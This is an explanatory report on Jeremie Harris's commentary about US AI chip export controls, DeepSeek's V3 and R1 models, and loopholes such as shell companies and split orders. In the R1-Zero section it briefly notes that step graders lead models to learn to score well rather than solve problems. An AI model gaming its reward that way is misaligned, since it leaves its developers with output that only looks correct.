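# Jeremie Harris's public commentary on AI policy, chip export controls and DeepSeek

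## Who Jeremie Harris is and what he comments on

Jeremie Harris is a co-founder of Gladstone AI, a small company that advises on artificial intelligence and national security, and a co-host of *Last Week in AI*, a weekly news podcast. On the podcast and in interviews, he talks about how the United States should handle its competition with China over AI. He often discusses American rules on selling AI chips abroad, the role the US government should play in building and securing the most advanced systems, and the Chinese company DeepSeek, whose models of late 2024 and early 2025 seemed to rival American ones at a fraction of the cost. These topics all bear on whether control over chips still gives the United States influence over how fast Chinese AI advances.

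Harris began as a physicist and published in quantum mechanics. According to Penguin Random House's author biography, *Jeremie Harris*, he went on to found SharpestMinds, a marketplace for AI mentoring, and hosted the podcast of Towards Data Science, an online publication about machine learning. In GZERO's interview *Avoiding extinction*, published after Gladstone's first report came out in March 2024, he traced his turn to policy to GPT-3, the language model OpenAI released in 2020. It persuaded him and his colleagues that the principle behind it could be extended much further and that AI capabilities were about to accelerate sharply. They began briefing American officials, and about a year before ChatGPT appeared they found a State Department team that shared their view of larger models. The department commissioned a risk assessment in late 2022, and Gladstone, then a four-person firm,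 won the contract. Accounts differ on whether Gladstone was founded in 2021 or 2022.

That contract produced the March 2024 report. A second report, by Harris and his brother Edouard, also a co-founder, followed in April 2025. It discusses a possible government-backed programme to build superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at all or almost all tasks. Gladstone's business is advising on the dangers that Harris describes in public. That is relevant context for his commentary, but it doesn't show whether his arguments about chips are sound.

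The Last Week in AI (2026) show notes name Harris as co-host with Andrey Kurenkov on every episode from number 252, recorded on 11 July 2026, to number 256, recorded on 3 September. They also give listeners a Gladstone email address, so he appears to still be linked to the company. GZERO called him its chief executive in 2024, but the address does not show whether he still holds that title. These episodes covered his usual subjects. One discussed allegations about export controls and Moonshot AI, a Chinese developer, and another discussed reports that Beijing might limit foreign access to China's best models.

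### Why compute became a target of policy

Compute is the processing power that developers use to train and run AI models, and specialised chips supply most of it. Harris and his brother base much of their forecast in *America's Superintelligence Project* (Harris and Harris, 2025) on compute. They cite scaling curves, which plot a model's performance against the computing power and data used to train it. Performance has risen steadily and predictably along these curves over many orders of magnitude, and the brothers expect it to keep rising as developers build larger clusters of chips. If they are right, a country that cannot get enough chips will fall behind however good its researchers are.

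Compute is also where China is weakest. In testimony to the Senate Foreign Relations Committee, Chhabra (2025) named energy, talent and compute as the resources that determine who leads in AI. He judged that China meaningfully lags only in compute, because it cannot make enough AI chips at home. Harris and Harris count access to chips among the things that make China a real competitor, alongside its engineers and power supply, but add "for now" in brackets. The two assessments are compatible, because a country can hold many imported chips and still be unable to manufacture their replacements. Export controls act on that dependence on imports.

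Chips are also easier to regulate than software because they are physical objects that a handful of companies make and that have to cross borders to reach a buyer. Cremean (2025), in the *Berkeley Technology Law Journal*, argues that export controls on AI software have limited effectiveness. Cremean applies a test from the American statute on controlling new technologies, which directs officials to consider how far foreign countries are developing the technology themselves, what a control would do to development in the United States, and whether it would limit the spread abroad. The same test can be applied to chip controls, and the disputes over DeepSeek are largely about its first and third questions.

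### How the controls work

Export controls are rules under which the US government forbids certain sales abroad or requires the seller to get a licence first. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security writes and administers the ones relevant here. Some depend on the product and its destination. For example, a chip above a set level of performance needs a licence to go to China, whoever the customer is. Others depend on the customer. Foreign organisations on the government's entity list cannot receive controlled goods without a licence, and for many of them officials refuse one by default. The rules also cover many goods made abroad with American technology, including chips that Nvidia designs in California and has manufactured in Taiwan. They cover chipmaking tools too, because a country with the right tools could eventually make its own chips instead of importing them.

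The first broad controls on AI chips came on 7 October 2022. They applied only to chips that crossed two thresholds, one for computing power and one for the speed of exchanging data with other chips, set at 600 gigabytes a second. Nvidia's H100, then its most powerful AI chip, crossed both, so Nvidia could not sell it to China without a licence.

Nvidia responded with the H800. Gregory C. Allen, in written testimony to the House science committee, described it as a degraded H100 developed for the Chinese market to comply with the October 2022 controls. Nvidia cut the speed of the links between chips from 900 to 400 gigabytes a second but did not reduce the chip's performance on the arithmetic used in AI training. Slower links delay training, because developers train a large model on thousands of chips at once and each chip has to wait for results from the others. But good engineers can reorganise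 the work so that the chips wait less, and the H800 remained a powerful chip.

On 17 October 2023 the Commerce Department closed the gap by dropping the threshold for link speed and scoring chips on processing performance, with a further test for performance relative to the chip's area. The score is the number of trillions of operations a chip can perform each second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 performs about 989 trillion 16-bit operations a second, so it scores roughly 15,800, against a main threshold of 4,800. The H800 has the same score, so the new rule covered it too. Nvidia's next chip for China, the H20, performs about 148 trillion such operations a second and scores a little under 2,400, where a lighter tier of restrictions began.

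| Chip | 16-bit operations per second (trillions) | Link speed (gigabytes per second) | Memory speed (terabytes per second) | Sale to China, up to May 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 989 | 900 | 3.35 | Licence needed throughout |
| H800 | 989 | 400 | 3.35 | Open until October 2023 |
| H20 | 148 | 900 | 4.0 | Open until April 2025 |

The H20 has about a seventh of the H100's processing performance, which is the measure the rule used, but its memory is faster. When a model writes an answer, the chip has to read the model's parameters from memory repeatedly, and the speed of that reading often limits how quickly the answer comes. The H20 is therefore much better suited to running models than to training them. This began to matter more once developers built models that reason at length before they reply, which uses a lot of inference-time compute, the processing power that a model uses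 while answering.

The history of the H800 also explains a disagreement about when the controls began. The policy researchers Heim and Huang argue in the newsletter ChinaTalk that real restrictions on AI chips started only in October 2023, so it was premature to call them a failure when DeepSeek's models appeared. The controls formally began a year earlier, but Chinese companies could still lawfully buy a chip with the H100's processing performance during that year, which makes Heim and Huang's date more convincing.

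The next large change, the diffusion rule, concerned countries other than China. The Biden administration issued it in January 2025, in its last days. Close allies could buy AI chips more or less freely, China and other countries under arms embargoes remained shut out, and most of the rest faced a cap on imports, with an exemption for small orders. The aim was to stop chips from reaching China through third countries and to keep the largest data centres in the United States and allied states. About a week later, on 20 January, DeepSeek released its reasoning model R1. CSIS's *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race* notes that this was also the day of President Trump's second inauguration. In April 2025 the new administration began to require a licence for selling the H20 to China. On 13 May, two days before companies would have had to comply with most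 of the diffusion rule, the Commerce Department announced that it was rescinding the rule.

These dates matter for interpreting Harris's statements. He and Kurenkov recorded their episode on R1, Last Week in AI's *#198* (2025), at the end of January 2025, when the diffusion rule was about two weeks old and the H20 was still freely on sale to China. (The show notes misprint the year as 2024.) The second Gladstone report came out in April, before the rescission. Chip policy and the podcast's agenda have both kept changing since. The Last Week in AI (2026) notes for an episode recorded on 18 March list an item about a licence for the H200, a more powerful Nvidia chip, and the security worries it had caused among senior Democrats.

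### The record of his views

Harris has an X account, @jeremiecharris, which is linked in the Last Week in AI show notes for episode 170, from 2024. The notes for the March 2026 episode link to his LinkedIn instead, though he may still use X. A search of thread archives, newsletters and news coverage found no readable copies of his posts. He may well have written on X about everything discussed below, but this report is based on his podcast comments and the 2025 report.

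The format affects what one can conclude about his opinions. A post on X carries an exact date and its author's name alone, and its words have usually been chosen with some care. But it is short, and it often answers somebody else's post, without which it can be hard to interpret. On podcasts, Harris speaks at length and shows his reasoning, including doubts that a post would have no room for, but he is improvising, sometimes within days of the news, and he cannot go back and fix a number. Transcripts also add errors. The transcript of *Securing Superintelligence*, a 2025 interview with both brothers on The Cognitive Revolution, has Harris calling the strategic situation an "overconstraint problem" where he almost certainly said "overconstrained". That error is harmless, but a similar one in the name of a chip could reverse the meaning of a claim, since H20 and H200 differ by a single digit.

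The Gladstone report was edited and draws on more than 100 interviews, so its claims deserve more weight as considered positions. However, many of its sources are anonymous, and some passages are redacted, with the length of the gaps randomised so that readers cannot tell how much is missing. The report does include some disagreement. Its claim that most laboratory executives underestimate foreign espionage has a footnote with the reply of a former OpenAI researcher, who guessed that the company's leaders understood the danger perfectly well and did not care.

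The larger difficulty in attributing views to Jeremie is that he wrote the report with his brother Edouard. In the Cognitive Revolution interview, the host, Nathan Labenz, asked what advantage superintelligence would give a country. Edouard doubted that it would give much of one under present conditions, because nobody yet knows how to control such a system. Jeremie agreed that control was an open question but called superintelligence "the decisive source of strategic advantage, full stop". In the report, the brothers predict a decisive advantage for whoever "builds and controls it first", and add that controlling it may not be easy. A reader couldn't tell from that passage which brother leans which way. A view can safely be called Jeremie's if he has both voiced it in conversation and signed it in the report. A sentence from the report alone is a joint position, and a remark from a single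 episode is evidence of what he thought at the time.

Some material that carries his name is not evidence of his views. Kurenkov hosted the Last Week in AI (2025) episode of 24 November with Michelle Lee in Harris's place, so an opinion aired on the show is not necessarily his. Episode descriptions can also mislead. Both brothers appeared in June 2025 on Limitless' podcast *U.S. vs China's Race to Superintelligence* (2025), which the show's producers described as explaining why "export controls alone won't save us". That may be a fair summary, but the wording is the producers'.

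## Whether DeepSeek's efficiency weakens the case for restricting compute

In December 2024 DeepSeek released V3, a general-purpose language model that scored close to the best American ones on standard tests. It released R1, a reasoning model, in January 2025, and anyone can download both. DeepSeek said that V3 had cost under $6 million to train on H800 chips. Some commentators concluded that export controls had failed, but Harris concluded that chips and the controls on them mattered more than before, because DeepSeek had shown how to get more out of every chip.

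### What the $5.6 million paid for

The figure comes from DeepSeek's *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), which gives a training cost of $5.576 million, based on 2.788 million hours of H800 time at an assumed rental price of $2 an hour. Training ran on a cluster of 2,048 chips. Pre-training, in which the model learned to predict 14.8 trillion tokens of text (words or parts of words), took 2.664 million of those hours. DeepSeek stated that the total excludes earlier research and trial runs.

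It also leaves out the cost of owning the chips. On the Last Week in AI episode about R1, Harris cited an estimate by the research firm SemiAnalysis that DeepSeek's servers had cost about $1.3 billion in total. He argued that this is the figure that matters for Nvidia's sales, because a company deciding whether to buy chips considers the cost of the whole cluster, not of a single training run.

The reasoning models added little to the training cost. *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang, Zhang et al., 2025) puts the extra training for R1 and its experimental forerunner, R1-Zero, at 147,000 H800 GPU hours, or $294,000, about 5% of what V3 took.

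The V3 figure is low but believable. V3 has 671 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers a model learns, but it is a "mixture of experts", which means it uses only some of them, 37 billion, for each token. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) applied ordinary scaling formulas to V3 and predicted about 2.5 million chip hours, close to what DeepSeek reported. Harris called R1 "absolutely on trend", and the longer record supports him. According to RAND's *DeepSeek's Lesson* (2025), better algorithms have halved the compute needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. At that rate, a model on the level of GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, should have needed about a sixth as much compute by December 2024.

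Nvidia's shares fell 17% after DeepSeek released R1, a loss that Harris's co-host Kurenkov put at $600 billion of market value. On X, the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen called R1 "AI's Sputnik moment". Harris thought the market had misread the news, though he was not certain that DeepSeek had caused the fall. President Trump's plan for tariffs of up to 100% on Taiwanese chips became public the day after the fall, and Harris wondered whether some traders had known in advance, though he offered no evidence of a leak.

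### How Harris read R1-Zero

Harris was more interested in R1-Zero than in R1. DeepSeek made R1-Zero by training V3 with reinforcement learning, in which a model produces answers and training makes the rewarded ones more likely. Other laboratories had tried training models on worked solutions written by people, or building a second model to grade each step of the reasoning. Harris explained on the podcast that such graders work poorly because they only approximate correctness, so the model learns to score well instead of solving the problem.

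DeepSeek used neither. R1-Zero wrote 16 answers to each question, and a program checked them against the known solution or ran the code they contained. The training method then scored each answer by subtracting the group's average reward from that answer's reward and dividing by the group's standard deviation. If four of the 16 answers are right, and a right answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43. Each right answer then scores about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6, and training pushes the model towards the right answers and away from the wrong ones. During training, R1-Zero's accuracy on a 2024 American mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

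The model's answers also grew much longer, although its training did not reward length. Harris described the model as "independently rediscovering and exploiting inference time scaling laws", meaning that answers tend to improve as a model spends more compute on them. He took this as a sign that the pattern is robust and that any laboratory training models this way would encounter it.

His account is right in outline. He left out a second reward, for putting the reasoning between the proper tags, but that hardly affects his point. The limit on length matters more. Guo and colleagues capped answers at 32,768 tokens for the first 8,200 training steps and then doubled the cap, at which point both accuracy and length jumped. The growth therefore depended partly on a decision to use more compute, which qualifies his description of the result as "organic" but fits his view that compute was the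 resource to use.

Harris's explanation for why R1-Zero switched languages in the middle of its reasoning is less well supported. He thought it was picking whichever language expressed a thought most compactly, and he called human readability a "tax" on performance. Guo and colleagues suggest it switched because V3 had learned mostly from Chinese and English text. When they rewarded a smaller model for keeping to one language, its mathematics scores held and its coding scores slipped slightly, so readability seems to reduce performance, but only by a small amount in that test.

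### From efficiency to export controls

Harris called the R1 results "strongly bullish for hardware". He estimated that R1 matched OpenAI's reasoning model o1 at about a thirtieth of the cost. He reasoned that each chip could therefore produce thirty times as much useful work, and that companies would buy more chips because demand for intelligence has no obvious ceiling. He applied the same reasoning to policy, arguing that compute "matters 30 times more than it did yesterday".

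The argument can be broken into four claims:

- A strong base model plus reinforcement learning produces a model that can reason.
- Such a model gives better answers when it has more inference-time compute.
- A gain in efficiency therefore raises the value of every chip.
- The side with more chips gains more from it.

R1-Zero is good evidence for the claim about reinforcement learning, at least where a program can check the answer. Kurenkov raised that limitation on the podcast, and Guo and colleagues concede that they know of no equally reliable reward for tasks such as writing. Their compute use also supports Harris's case. The later training worked with little compute because DeepSeek had already trained V3, which took about 95% of the combined hours, so a laboratory without the compute for a strong base model could not have done the same.

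More thinking gives better answers only in models that have learned to use the extra time. *R1-Zero's "Aha Moment" in Visual Reasoning on a 2B Non-SFT Model* (2025) describes an attempt to improve small image-and-text models by rewarding longer answers. The answers grew longer, but accuracy stayed about the same. This doesn't contradict the results for R1-Zero, which was rewarded for correct answers, but it shows that length alone doesn't improve accuracy. R1 sometimes reasons far too long about easy questions.

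The factor of thirty is the least reliable part. On the podcast, Harris switched between the price of running R1 and the cost of training V3. RAND put R1's running cost at 4% of o1's, a factor of 25, but noted that DeepSeek's profit margins might be thin. If so, part of the gap comes from pricing, and the actual saving in compute could be much smaller.

Even if the factor were exact, the conclusion about controls would not follow. Suppose American laboratories have ten times as much compute as Chinese ones, and both sides get a thirtyfold efficiency gain, as they would here because DeepSeek published its methods. Their effective compute rises from 10 units and 1 unit to 300 and 30. The absolute gap is much larger, but the ratio is still ten to one. On scaling curves, multiplying compute by a given factor improves performance by roughly the same amount each time, so a tenfold lead gives about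 the same advantage as before, not thirty times as much.

The stronger conclusion requires each doubling of compute to improve performance more than it used to, and Harris did say that the curve had become steeper. Reasoning models give some support for this, because they added a second way of turning compute into performance. V3's efficiency gains fit the old formulas, so they aren't evidence of a steeper curve.

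Whether efficiency weakens the controls also depends on their purpose. Heim and Huang distinguish between an "access effect", by which efficiency lets smaller players reach a given capability, and a "performance effect", by which it lets companies with large clusters build something better. The performance effect matters most if the aim is to keep American models ahead, and in that case Harris is broadly right. But if the controls are meant to keep China from a particular dangerous capability, the access effect matters most, and efficiency does weaken them, so that they can only delay China. At the rate of progress RAND gives, a developer with a tenth of its rival's compute would reach a given capability about 27 months later, assuming that it learned of every new method at once. Harris partly accepted this. He expected Western models to pull clearly ahead, but he also expected the gap between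 open and closed models to keep closing.

A country also needs enough electricity to run its chips. Later in the same episode, Harris said that America's biggest gap relative to China was in supplying electricity for large data centres, and that America had more or less all the hardware it could use. If he is right, America's lead in chips is a smaller advantage than it would seem from the number of chips alone.

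### Whether scarcity made DeepSeek efficient

The opposing argument is that the controls helped produce DeepSeek. Brookings' *DeepSeek shows the limits of US export controls on AI chips* (2025), which appeared two days before Harris recorded, argues that scarcity forced Chinese engineers to use chips more efficiently, a pressure that engineers with plenty of chips feel little of. By this account, the controls may be speeding up China's progress in AI, and once China can make its own advanced chips, it will have both the hardware and the better methods.

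The V3 report, for example, describes DualPipe, a scheduling method DeepSeek wrote that hides most of the delay from the H800's slow links by keeping the chips calculating while data moves between them. A company with H100s would have had less reason to write it. But DeepSeek also did much of its arithmetic in 8-bit numbers, which are faster to process and take up less memory, so they save money on any cluster that supports them.

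In RAND's commentary, Ashley Lin and Lennart Heim give three replies. First, American companies also work constantly on efficiency, so DeepSeek's gains need no special explanation. Second, scarce compute may encourage efficiency, but it also limits the experiments a company can run to discover better methods. Third, the controls had not yet had time to work, because DeepSeek had bought a cluster of 10,000 older Nvidia chips before the restrictions and trained V3 on H800s, which the first rules allowed. Heim and Huang make similar points, but Heim co-wrote both pieces, so they are not independent support.

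The point about timing is the most persuasive of these. V3 provides little evidence of how a company would fare if it could buy neither the H100 nor the H800. Lin and Heim are less convincing when they argue that startups with little compute would lead the field if scarcity led to innovation. Startups are also short of money and staff, so their failure to lead does not show the effect of compute alone.

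Heim and Huang also quote Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, who said that Chinese developers needed four times the computing power for comparable results. They needed twice as much because their training was less efficient, and twice as much again because they used data less efficiently. He said the problem was the embargo on high-end chips and had "never been funding". Harris relied on the same complaint when he said that the controls were "absolutely hitting them". Liang has some interest in blaming the supply of chips, but his remark is hard to reconcile with the idea that scarcity helped DeepSeek on balance.

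Brookings shows that DeepSeek did well with few chips, but its argument requires showing that DeepSeek would have done worse with more. On the podcast, Harris asked how much stronger DeepSeek would have been with more hardware, and he could not answer with evidence either. His guess that more chips would have helped is more plausible, since a company with more chips can still choose to use them carefully.

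### Whether secrecy matters as much as chips

In Gladstone's April 2025 report, Harris and Harris drew a different lesson from V3. They wrote that researchers at leading American laboratories believe a single insight can make training ten times more efficient, and that one expert can pass it to another in ten minutes. They gave V3 as proof. In a footnote, they credited three new, "conceptually simple" techniques with improving its compute efficiency more than tenfold, a claim the V3 report only partly supports.

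| Technique | Already in DeepSeek's previous model, V2? | Benefit according to the V3 report |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeekMoE (a mixture-of-experts design) | Yes | Cheaper training |
| Multi-head latent attention | Yes | Less memory needed when answering |
| Multi-token prediction | No | Higher scores on most tests |

Only DeepSeekMoE clearly cuts the cost of training. Multi-token prediction, in which the model learns to predict more than the next token, raised one coding score from 44.5 to 53.7 in a trial on a large model, but a general knowledge score fell slightly. The nearest support for a tenfold gain is a comparison with Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which uses eleven times as many parameters for each token as V3 and scored lower on most of the tests. Training cost rises with the number of parameters in use, so a saving of about that size is reasonable against that model. But the saving comes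 mostly from the mixture-of-experts design, and the V3 report cites versions of that idea published in 2021. DualPipe and the 8-bit training, which were new at this scale, are engineering projects that an expert could describe in ten minutes but would need much longer to reproduce.

V3 is thus a poor example of a valuable secret, though such secrets may well exist. If they do, the efficiency they provide multiplies the benefit of having more chips. A country with ten times the chips and a method ten times as efficient has a hundredfold lead. Losing either advantage would cut that lead to tenfold, so on the report's numbers, secrecy matters as much as hardware.

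The two advantages differ in how long they last. At RAND's rate, ordinary progress matches a tenfold gain in efficiency in about 27 months, and rivals can find good ideas for themselves, as DeepSeek did. Harris and Harris also treat chips as the fallback if an adversary steals a model's weights (its learned parameters). They warn that such a theft would instantly erase the developer's lead in pre-training, but whoever has more inference-time compute could still get better results from the same model. This fits the argument Harris made in January and gives the controls a purpose even if laboratories fail to keep their secrets.

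### The distillation allegations

Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another. In late January 2025, OpenAI said it had seen signs that DeepSeek had done this with OpenAI's models, against OpenAI's terms of use. If so, some of what V3 and R1 could do depended on American compute, and the reported costs make DeepSeek look more efficient than it was.

Guo and colleagues at DeepSeek say that V3's pre-training used only ordinary web pages and e-books, and that the company did not deliberately add output from OpenAI's models in the last phase of pre-training. They acknowledge that some of the web pages contained many answers written by those models, and that V3 may have learned from them indirectly. According to the V3 report, the example answers used for later tuning came from DeepSeek's own models. Nobody outside the company can check these claims from the published weights.

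DeepSeek used about 800,000 examples to distill R1's style of reasoning into much smaller models, which then did better than their original versions. This exposes a gap in Harris's argument, because chip controls do little to prevent copying that takes far less compute than building the original model. But distillation depends on someone else having built a stronger model first, so it helps followers keep up more than it helps them overtake.

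### Later remarks and later models

In January 2025, Harris predicted that within six to twelve months the contest would again depend on who had the most compute, and that DeepSeek would struggle without very large state support. He thought R1 had arrived at an unusual moment, when reasoning models were new and no company had yet devoted its full stock of chips to them. The April report similarly says that firms like DeepSeek could build near-frontier systems "at least in these still-early days" of inference-time compute.

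A similar argument appeared on the podcast a year later. The summary published with Last Week in AI's *#231* (2026) lists as one of the episode's main points that Chinese laboratories are short of compute for training because serving their users takes up so much of it. It also reports that Justin Lin of Alibaba put the chance of Chinese laboratories overtaking OpenAI and Anthropic below 20%. The summary does not make clear whether Harris or Kurenkov made the point about compute, so it is only weak evidence of Harris's view.

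DeepSeek has continued to make its models more efficient. Huxiu's *政策、竞争两头夹击，国模未来看昇腾？* (2026), a Chinese commentary for investors, describes V4.1 Flash, released in September 2026. The model has 552 billion parameters but uses about 8 billion to process input and 16 billion to generate output, compared with 37 billion for V3. An update in October cut the cost of a typical agent task from 3.3 yuan to 1.3. The commentary treats the model as a rival to the lighter Western models, not the best ones. That is consistent with Harris's forecast but does little to confirm it, since DeepSeek built this model to be cheap.

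The chips DeepSeek runs on pose a more serious problem for Harris. In February 2025, RAND called Huawei's AI chips uncompetitive and said they were falling further behind. TechNode's *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips* (2026) reports that by December 2026 DeepSeek was running V4.1 Flash commercially on Huawei's Ascend chips and had published the software for doing so. *Domestic computing shares rise as DeepSeek open-sources inference code* (Chu, 2026), in the state-run Global Times, reports DeepSeek's claim that its own operations have proved the chips fit for this work. Harris's argument in January 2025 rested heavily on inference-time compute, and inference is the first use for which Chinese chips have become usable. The controls can still limit how many such chips China makes, but they no longer keep it dependent on Nvidia to run a competitive model.

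Training on Huawei chips is still unproven. The Information's *DeepSeek Bets Big on Huawei Chips to Bypass U.S. Export Controls* reports that Liang told investors he expected Huawei's training chips to start arriving as early as the fourth quarter. *DeepSeek V5 reportedly targets Huawei Ascend 950 training in 2027* (Li, 2026) describes a plan to use them as the main hardware for DeepSeek's next model. TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly plans to train V5 model on Huawei Ascend chips* (2026) traces that plan to unnamed industry sources in a Chinese financial newspaper. Huxiu's commentary says the difficulty is getting ten thousand or more chips to communicate quickly and recover from faults, and predicts no full verdict before 2028. A successful V5 would give China the combination that Brookings warned of, efficient methods and its own chips to run them on, while a failure would give Harris a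 much better case than V3 and R1 did.

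## How chip controls are evaded and what Harris would change

Harris's case for restricting compute depends on effective controls, and he thinks the American ones can be evaded. In their April 2025 report, Harris and Harris describe how Chinese companies get around the rules by buying under new names and making good use of chips that fall just within the technical limits. They want the government to approve buyers in advance instead of listing forbidden ones, and to ban a wider range of hardware.

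### How companies get round the rules

The entity list restricts companies by name. A listed company can set up a subsidiary, or have someone register a shell company with no real business of its own, and order chips through the new firm. Registering a company is quick and cheap, but tracing its owners takes an investigation, so the new firm can usually place orders before officials discover the connection. According to Harris and Harris, Chinese firms have used this method to get controlled chips from TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes Nvidia's processors.

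Factories pose a similar problem. SMIC, China's leading chipmaker, connected two plants with a "wafer bridge" that carried silicon wafers between them during production. The brothers cite SemiAnalysis's finding that American rules treated the plants as separate, and only one was on the entity list. A machine delivered lawfully to the unlisted plant could therefore process wafers from the listed one. Officials could fix this by listing both plants, but only after someone had noticed the bridge.

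The brothers also object to rules that depend on narrow technical specifications. On ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY POD* about the H20, Lennart Heim described a pattern in which the government draws a line and a new chip appears just below it. This lawful trade may have mattered more than smuggling. TBPN's *Institute for Progress researcher* (2025), a digest of an interview with Tim Fist of that Washington think tank, puts shipments of the H20 to China in 2024 at more than a million, and estimates that smugglers brought in 100,000 controlled chips. On the government's scale, a million H20s have about 2.4 billion points of processing performance, while the smuggled chips would have about 1.6 billion even if they were all H100s.

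### The small-order exemption

The brothers' main example of a loophole comes from the diffusion rule, which capped some countries at 50,000 advanced chips. They point out that orders under 1,700 chips did not count towards the cap. Thirty orders of 1,699 would bring in 50,970 chips, more than the cap itself. BIS's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Regulatory Framework for the Responsible Diffusion* (2025), a press release from the bureau that administers the controls, confirms that low-volume orders fell outside the national caps.

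The rule was stricter than the brothers suggest. BIS limited the exemption to 26.9 million points of processing performance per owner per calendar year, which is about 1,700 H100s, or fewer of any stronger chip. All of an owner's orders in a year counted toward the same limit, so thirty orders of 1,699 in one year would have needed thirty owners. No owner could have its headquarters or ultimate parent company in China. Sellers had to ship directly to the owner, not through distributors, and send the government a certificate from the owner within 30 days. They also had to report shipments above 3.2 million points, or roughly 200 H100s.

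These conditions narrowed the loophole but did not close it. A network of shell companies could have supplied thirty owners, and a company that exists to hide its Chinese parent would presumably have signed a false certificate. But the scheme would have left thirty false statements in government files, making it riskier than the brothers' short description implies. Nobody found out how well the exemption would have resisted abuse, because the Commerce Department rescinded the rule before most of it applied.

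### Approved buyers and broader bans

Under a whitelist, or list of approved buyers, a new shell company can buy nothing until it has shown who owns it, so officials no longer have to find the company to block its purchases. Harris and Harris would use whitelists to restrict who can buy from chip designers, chip factories, and makers of photolithography machines (which print circuits onto silicon) and the optics for those machines. They would also broaden the bans, because Chinese engineers have shown that they can build large training clusters from old and mismatched chips.

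Each measure would stop only some kinds of evasion. Two of the routes below, smuggling chips after a lawful sale and renting them abroad, became more prominent in the disputes that followed the report.

| Way round the controls | Effect of a whitelist | Effect of a broader chip ban |
|---|---|---|
| Buying through a subsidiary or shell company | Blocks it unless the buyer hides its owner | Little |
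| Selling a chip just below the limit | Little, if the buyer has approval | Blocks it |
| Smuggling after a lawful sale | Helps if officials track the chips | Little |
| Renting chips in a foreign data centre | Helps if approval restricts who may rent | Little |

The brothers favor such blunt measures because they think even the best technical advice available to BIS is unlikely to anticipate how Chinese companies will work around narrow rules. Fist, by contrast, wanted a dedicated government team to identify AI bottlenecks six months ahead and act before companies could stockpile.

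The history of the H20 gives Fist's view some support. *The H20 Problem*, from the Institute for Progress, argued in April 2025 that sales of the chip already broke a rule against supplying Chinese supercomputers, whatever the chip's specifications. Shortly afterwards, Nvidia disclosed that the government had told it the same thing. Officials therefore had the power to act before they used it, and the delay looks more like slowness or reluctance than a failure to foresee the problem. A broader ban would not make officials less reluctant, but it would leave them fewer decisions to put off.

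Whitelisting was also less of a departure than the report suggests. The diffusion rule required a licence for advanced chips worldwide, with exceptions for particular buyers. Companies from most countries not under arms embargoes could apply for approved status, which would have let each company install the equivalent of about 40,000 H100s per country in early 2025, rising to 320,000 in 2027. Apart from its exemption for small orders, the rule treated chips much like the brothers wanted to treat chipmaking machines.

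### What the remedy would cost

Allied countries would bear much of the cost. The most advanced photolithography machines come from ASML in the Netherlands and contain optics from Carl Zeiss in Germany, so a whitelist for them would need support from governments whose companies would lose sales. The Wire China's *Walling Off China* (2025) describes a smaller step in the same direction. A rule of 29 August 2025 required Intel, Samsung and SK Hynix to get individual licences to send equipment to their own subsidiaries in China. The government applied a similar restriction to TSMC, so the immediate burden fell on American, South Korean and Taiwanese companies.

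CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework* warned that countries under the caps might build less advanced AI systems of their own and slowly drift away from American control. It added that the rule gave them a reason to favour open-source models, because its controls on model weights did not cover weights anyone could download. Harris and Harris want limits on access to "the Chinese and other markets", which would risk the same reaction from more countries.

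In January 2026, Last Week in AI reported Chinese orders for as many as 2 million H200s at an average price of $27,000. Those orders would be worth up to $54 billion to sellers, though Nvidia had only 700,000 of the chips in stock.

A whitelist's effect on enforcement staff is harder to judge. It would save investigators from chasing each new shell company, but licensing officers would have to vet every legitimate customer and then check that approved buyers did not resell. Fist already thought that smuggling had outgrown the government's capacity to stop it. Sorting orders by size would save some effort. Fudan University analysts describe an American plan under which projects buying more than 1,000 chips would probably need government approval before anyone could apply for an export licence, while small orders would face lighter requirements. The analysts saw even the lighter tier as a way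 to bring scattered buyers under American supervision.

### Harris's defence of the controls

On podcasts, Harris has spent more time defending the controls than listing their faults. In June 2025 he told Limitless that China could not get Nvidia's Blackwell chips, the generation after the H100 and H200, and was "stuck on the H20". That was slightly out of date, because Nvidia had needed a licence to sell even the H20 to China since April. He predicted that Chinese laboratories would produce true frontier models that year and Chinese state media would present them as proof that the controls had failed. He urged the United States to keep the controls anyway, repeating his point from January that neither side had yet used its full stock of chips for inference.

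This argument makes the controls hard to discredit in the short run, since it explains Chinese successes in advance. But it can be tested, because it implies that the American lead should widen once both countries are using all their chips. Harris seems to have concluded that this had happened by January 2026, when he discussed the controls on Last Week in AI. The transcript does not label its speakers, but the co-host who said "the export controls were working" was almost certainly Harris, because he was responding to items that Kurenkov had introduced. His evidence was that Chinese developers were complaining about a lack of compute, though those developers had an interest in persuading Washington to sell them more chips.

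The producers' line that controls alone "won't save us" fairly describes the Limitless conversation, although Edouard raised most of the doubts. He said China might smuggle in meaningful numbers of American chips, guessed that the American lead in chips would last at least two or three years, and prioritized better security at the laboratories. Jeremie agreed about security. He would bet on the United States to build the most advanced systems first, but he expected China to steal them immediately under existing conditions. Neither brother treated this as a reason to relax the controls.

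### Whether tight controls help Huawei

Phenomenal World (2025) credits the personal lobbying of Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, with persuading President Trump to drop the ban on selling H20 chips to China, on the argument that America is better off if China depends on American-designed chips. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia says H20 export controls didn’t stop China’s AI progress* quotes the company's claim that the controls "only stifled U.S. economic and technology leadership". David Sacks, Trump's adviser on AI in 2025, similarly argued that a ban would hand the Chinese market to Huawei. Neither man appears to have been responding to Harris.

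They argue that Chinese developers who cannot buy from Nvidia will buy from Huawei. Huawei then earns money to improve its chips, and programmers write software for them, which makes it easier for the next customer to switch. Eventually Huawei might compete with Nvidia in other countries.

Whether this works depends on how many chips Huawei can make. If Huawei already sells everything it produces, an Nvidia chip sold to China adds to the country's total compute and takes no business from Huawei. Edouard told Limitless that China's main constraint was the number of working chips its factories produced. Orders for 2 million H200s suggest that domestic supply was still well short of demand half a year later. As Huawei's output grows, Nvidia's sales will replace more of Huawei's, and Huang's argument will strengthen.

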